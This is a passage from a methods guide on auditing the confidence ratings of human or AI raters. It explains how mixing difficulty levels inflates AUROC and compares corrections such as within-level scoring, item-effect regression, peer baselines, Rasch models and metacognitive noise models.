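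For confidence ratings, difficulty takes the place of age, and the method compares each right answer only with wrong answers at the same difficulty level. Averaging over the right answers gives the 0.78 in the table. An auditor who mainly wants to find errors can average over the wrong answers instead, which gives 0.58.

Janes, Longton and Pepe, in *Accommodating covariates in ROC analysis*, distinguish three ways in which a variable like age can matter, and each has a counterpart here:

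- It may change the marker among people without the disease. Likewise, raters may be more confident on easy items even when they are wrong, and the adjusted curve corrects for this.
- It may change how well the marker works. Confidence usually separates right from wrong answers better on easy items, so the auditor should show the curve for each level as well as the average.
- It may predict the disease by itself. Difficulty predicts errors, so the auditor can ask how much confidence adds to it.

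Coarse difficulty levels can still contain inflation, because items within a level can differ in difficulty. If a "hard" level with 55% accuracy consists of equal numbers of items at 50% and 60%, a rater who only tells these two groups apart gets an AUROC of 0.55 within the level. A continuous measure of difficulty avoids this weakness. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* (2018) describes a flexible model that an auditor could, in principle, use with such a measure. The paper uses the model to adjust the accuracy of body mass index for age and gender, and free software is available in the R package AROC.

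### How few errors remain

Separate scoring quickly runs short of errors. In an audit of 200 items, half at 55% and half at 95%, a rater would make about 45 errors on the hard items and 5 on the easy ones. The last column shows where 95% of AUROCs would fall if confidence on a fine-grained scale were pure chance:

| Items | Right answers | Wrong answers | Pairs | AUROCs expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
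| Hard | 55 | 45 | 2,475 | 0.39 to 0.61 |
| Easy | 95 | 5 | 475 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| All | 150 | 50 | 7,500 | 0.41 to 0.59 |

An AUROC of 0.70 on the easy items would therefore be unremarkable for a rater with no insight. Each of the five errors determines a fifth of that score, so moving one from the lowest confidence to the highest lowers the AUROC by 0.2. In about one audit in eight, the rater would make two errors or fewer on the easy items. The auditor would need 900 easy items to expect as many errors as on the 100 hard ones.

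The equally weighted average of the two levels still has much of this noise, with a chance range of 0.36 to 0.64. Weighting by pairs reduces the range to 0.40 to 0.60, almost as narrow as for the whole pool, but the average then mostly reflects the hard items.

The uneven distribution of errors across difficulty levels reduces precision more than splitting the trials by level does. When Rahnev made 2% of the ratings less accurate, his 17 measures fell by an average of 1.04 standard deviations of their random variation with 400 trials, and by 0.35 with 50 trials. Averaging eight separate sets of 50 trials would divide the random variation by √8, which raises 0.35 to 0.99, close to the result for 400 trials analysed together. So splitting and averaging loses little precision if every level has a reasonable number of errors.

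This calculation ignores the bias that some measures have in small samples. Rahnev recommends at least 100 trials per person, and ideally 400 for research on differences between people. The M-ratio has a further problem in the example, because d' is only 0.25 on the hard items, and the easy items have too few errors for a stable estimate.

### Adjusting for variability

A researcher who has already run a staircase can calculate how much each person's stimuli varied and include this in a regression. Rahnev and Fleming suggest this as an approximate correction. They warn that inflation is unlikely to rise linearly with variability, so a simple regression probably won't remove all of the inflation.

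Inflation can grow faster than the accuracy gap between easy and hard items, because a larger gap also makes the difference in difficulty more noticeable. Suppose a rater has no within-level sensitivity and an overall accuracy of 75% on equal numbers of easy and hard items. If accuracy differs by 10 percentage points between the levels and the rater gives the easier of two items the higher rating 60% of the time, the AUROC is 0.513. With a gap of 20 points, the rater might get the order right 70% of the time, which gives an AUROC of 0.553. Doubling the gap therefore quadruples the inflation, from 0.013 to 0.053. Once the rater recognises every easy item, further increases in the gap add less.

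The regression can also remove real differences. Rahnev and Fleming found a negative correlation between variability and single-contrast scores, which may mean that poor metacognition makes staircases vary more. If so, adjusting for variability makes people with poor metacognition look better than they are.

### A worked case

*Iconic versus working memory metacognition to evaluate the richness of perception* applies several of these corrections to the same data. It is a registered report, so the journal reviewed the hypotheses and methods before the researchers collected the data. The 101 participants saw a ring of letters for a quarter of a second. Either a quarter of a second or eight seconds later, the screen showed which letter to locate, and they clicked where it had been and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The short delay tested iconic memory and the long one tested working memory.

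Each delay had its own staircase, which added a letter after a right answer and removed one after a wrong answer. This kept accuracy near 50% at both delays. The type 2 AUROC was higher for working memory, with a Cohen's d of 0.47.

The two staircases did not produce the same mixture, since the number of letters varied more in the iconic condition (d = 0.38). The researchers therefore added three checks that were not in the registered plan:

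- **Direction.** The extra variation should have favoured the iconic scores, not working memory.
- **Regression.** With variability in the model, working memory still had an AUROC 0.028 higher (standard error 0.007). The coefficient for variability was 0.007 (standard error 0.004) and not significant.
- **One set size.** For each person and delay, the researchers kept only the trials with the most common number of letters. Working memory still scored higher (P = 0.023, with a threshold of 0.025), but the effect size fell to 0.23.

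The argument from direction assumes that people's confidence followed the number of letters equally closely at both delays. With eight seconds to think, they may have given that number more weight, which would inflate the working memory scores. The regression showed no significant difference between the delays in how variability related to the AUROC, but this doesn't rule out a difference.

Restricting the data to one set size is the best of the three checks because it removes the variation directly. The smaller effect is hard to interpret because having fewer trials also makes the scores noisier, which lowers Cohen's d. The test could not rule out a difference of more than 0.325 standard deviations, but the observed difference was only 0.23, so the researchers go too far in concluding that it was still large enough to matter. The reanalysis supports the direction of the original result but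 leaves its size uncertain.

### Regression with item effects

With several raters judging the same items, an auditor can estimate the difficulty of every item within the analysis. A logistic regression does this with

log[p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁ × confidence + rater effect + item effect,

where p is the probability that the rater is right. The rater effect allows for differences in skill and the item effect for differences in difficulty. If b₁ is 0.41, each step up the confidence scale multiplies the odds of being right by about 1.5 for a given rater and item.

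In *Type-1 error inflation in the traditional by-participant analysis to metamemory accuracy*, Murayama, Sakaki and colleagues (2014) recommend such models for another reason. Suppose people's predictions about which words they will remember are useless across all possible words, but happen to be slightly informative for the 40 words in an experiment. Because people tend to find the same words memorable, nearly everyone's score will be slightly too high. With enough participants, a test of the average score will be significant, although the result wouldn't hold for other words. In their simulations, ignoring item effects sometimes raised the false-positive rate to about 30%. An auditor who generalises from 200 outputs to next month's outputs faces the same risk.

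Pratte (2010) addressed a related concern in research on recognition memory, where ROC curves are typically asymmetric. It found that the asymmetry remained when the analysis took into account differences between participants and between items. Many theories treat the asymmetry as a feature of memory, but it could have come from analyses that ignore those differences.

Adding an item effect doesn't automatically limit the comparison to answers about the same item. These models usually treat the item effects as draws from a bell curve and pull uncertain estimates towards the average, which can leave some of the difference between easy and hard items in b₁. To prevent this, the auditor can subtract each item's average confidence from the ratings before fitting the model. The model should also allow b₁ to differ between raters, because assuming they all share one value can produce far too many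 false positives. The method needs several raters per item, and b₁ is harder to explain to a supervisor than an AUROC.

### Comparing a rater with their peers

A peer baseline is simpler. To assess one rater, the auditor calculates the share of other raters who got each item right and checks how well that share predicts whether this rater was right. The auditor then adds the rater's confidence as a second predictor. Janes and colleagues call any improvement in the prediction incremental value.

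For two of the raters in the earlier audit example, and with enough peers to identify the easy and hard items perfectly, the AUROCs on the half-and-half pool would be:

| Rater | Peers' accuracy alone | Confidence alone | Both | Gain from confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty only | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0 |
| Errors only | 0.767 | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.059 |

The first rater has the higher AUROC, but its ratings add nothing to what the auditor already knew from the peers' results. The second rater's gain looks small because the peers' results already rank most pairs correctly. The within-level score of 0.65 better describes the second rater's ability, while the gain measures how useful the ratings are to someone who already has the peers' results.

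The baseline needs a good number of peers. With only five, some hard items look easy by chance, and the peers' accuracy alone gives an AUROC of 0.734. The "difficulty only" rater would then appear to add 0.033 to the baseline, only because the peers measured difficulty imprecisely. The peers must also find the same items hard as the model being tested does. The medical exam results showed that human accuracy can be a poor guide to what is hard for a model.

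Estimates of an item's difficulty need to exclude the answer under examination. If an auditor labels every item the rater got wrong as hard and the rest as easy, neither level contains both right and wrong answers to compare. Including the rater's answer in an average across raters is a milder error that is easier to miss. Suppose five raters each have a 75% chance of being right on every item, so difficulty doesn't vary at all. The share of right answers on each item still predicts a rater's correctness with an AUROC of 0.78 if it includes that rater's own answer, compared with 0.5 if it doesn't.

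An auditor can have a model judge each output many times in separate runs, so that no other judges are needed. The auditor can then estimate an output's difficulty from the other runs, or compare the model's confidence in right and wrong judgements of the same output, as Zhou and colleagues did with answers to the same question. But this comparison excludes outputs that the model always judges correctly or always judges incorrectly, so it can't show whether the model is less confident when it makes its most consistent mistakes.

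Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Confidence Alignment for LLM Self-Assessment*, estimated difficulty from many models at once. They gave 100 medical questions to 20 language models under five different prompts and treated each combination as a separate examinee. They then fitted a Rasch model, which gives every examinee an ability θ and every question a difficulty b:

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

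Each model then estimated the probability that its own answer was wrong, and Chen and colleagues compared this estimate with the probability from the Rasch model. Telling the models how often examinees were expected to miss each question brought the two probabilities closer together. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error score fell from 4.13 to 1.59, while GPT-5's started at 1.06 and hardly changed.

Scoring confidence against Rasch probabilities is a good way to measure difficulty tracking, but it can't measure whether a model detects its own errors. The Rasch probability for a given model and question is the same whether the answer was right or wrong. If it implies a 30% chance of error and the model correctly recognises that its answer is wrong, reporting a 100% chance of error makes its score worse. An auditor can use Rasch difficulty estimates to group questions into levels, but should then score confidence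 against whether each answer was actually right.

### Fitting one model to several levels

For experiments with several conditions, Rahnev recommends models of how people form confidence. These models can give each difficulty level its own d' and use a single parameter to describe the quality of the person's confidence.

In the lognormal metacognitive noise model, a person's confidence criteria vary from trial to trial. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* gives the formula, in which the distance between a confidence criterion and the decision criterion follows a lognormal distribution. Lognormal values are always positive, so a confidence criterion can't cross the decision criterion. The parameter of interest is the spread of the distribution, and a larger spread means worse metacognition.

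CASANDRE, the model that Boundy-Singer, Ziemba and Goris, in *Confidence reflects a noisy decision reliability estimate* (2022), propose, places the problem elsewhere. A person divides the strength of the evidence by an estimate of how noisy it is:

confidence = |evidence − decision criterion| / estimated noise.

The noise estimate is right on average but varies from trial to trial. Suppose the evidence lies 2 units from the criterion and the noise is 1 unit. The correct confidence value is 2, but a person gets 4 on a trial where they estimate the noise at 0.5, and 1 on a trial where they estimate it at 2. In the model, "meta-uncertainty" is how much these estimates vary.

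Boundy-Singer and colleagues simulated experiments with 100 or 1,000 trials and 2 or 20 stimulus conditions. The median estimate of meta-uncertainty was close to the true value in all four designs. Individual estimates were more reliable with more trials and slightly more reliable with more conditions.

Evidence on how reliably meta-uncertainty can be measured in real people is mixed. When 14 people repeated a task after about a month, their two meta-uncertainty estimates correlated at 0.78, but with so few people, the true correlation could be from about 0.4 to 0.9. Rahnev's comparison across days found a reliability of only 0.21 for meta-uncertainty and 0.29 for lognormal noise. His data had a single difficulty level, which may put CASANDRE at a disadvantage. But meta-uncertainty was also the least precise of his 17 measures, with just over half the average precision of the others.

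Model fit doesn't determine which model to use. Shekhar (2023) compared 14 models of confidence, and the lognormal model fitted best in two of three experiments. But Boundy-Singer and colleagues found that CASANDRE explained an earlier data set from the lognormal model's developers as well as the lognormal model did.

Across six experiments with 160 people and 243,000 trials, meta-uncertainty was also higher when the task included more levels of stimulus uncertainty. Boundy-Singer and colleagues expected this because the noise on each trial is harder to judge when it can take many values. The experiments also differed in other ways, so the number of levels may not be the only cause. If their explanation is right, a varied pool of items can make a person look better on the AUROC and worse on meta-uncertainty.

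CASANDRE therefore doesn't separate error detection from difficulty tracking. A person with low meta-uncertainty judges the reliability of each decision well, which Boundy-Singer and colleagues distinguish from telling right decisions from wrong ones. Neither model describes a rater who ignores the evidence and sorts items only by difficulty, because both assume that confidence depends on the evidence for each answer. Before interpreting meta-uncertainty, the auditor should check that the fitted model reproduces the actual ratings for right and wrong answers at each difficulty level.

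These models can also be used outside perception. *Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making* applies CASANDRE to choices between a lottery and a safe amount, using the difference in their value to the person as the strength of the evidence. For AI outputs, a difficulty estimate from other raters could be used in a similar way. But this would need custom programming and testing, so separate scoring and a peer baseline are better first choices for most audits.

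### What an audit report should state

A reader can interpret an audit's scores only if the report describes the item pool and the comparisons behind them. It should state:

- how the auditor chose the items, whether all raters judged the same ones, and how closely the mixture matches the work ahead
- how the auditor estimated difficulty, from how many other raters, and whether the estimate excluded the answers being scored
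- the numbers of right and wrong answers at each difficulty level and how often the rater used each confidence rating
- the AUROC for the whole pool and for each level, with confidence intervals and the weights behind any average
- the AUROC from other raters' accuracy alone, and how much the rater's confidence adds to it
- d' next to any M-ratio, and whether the M-ratio comes from one level or several.

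A paper could report the central result for the "difficulty only" rater on 200 items in two sentences: "The AUROC was 0.77 across 100 items with 55% accuracy and 100 with 95% accuracy, but 0.50 within each level, based on 45 errors on hard items and 5 on easy ones. Other raters' accuracy predicted this rater's errors as well as the rater's own confidence ratings did, and adding those ratings did not improve the prediction."
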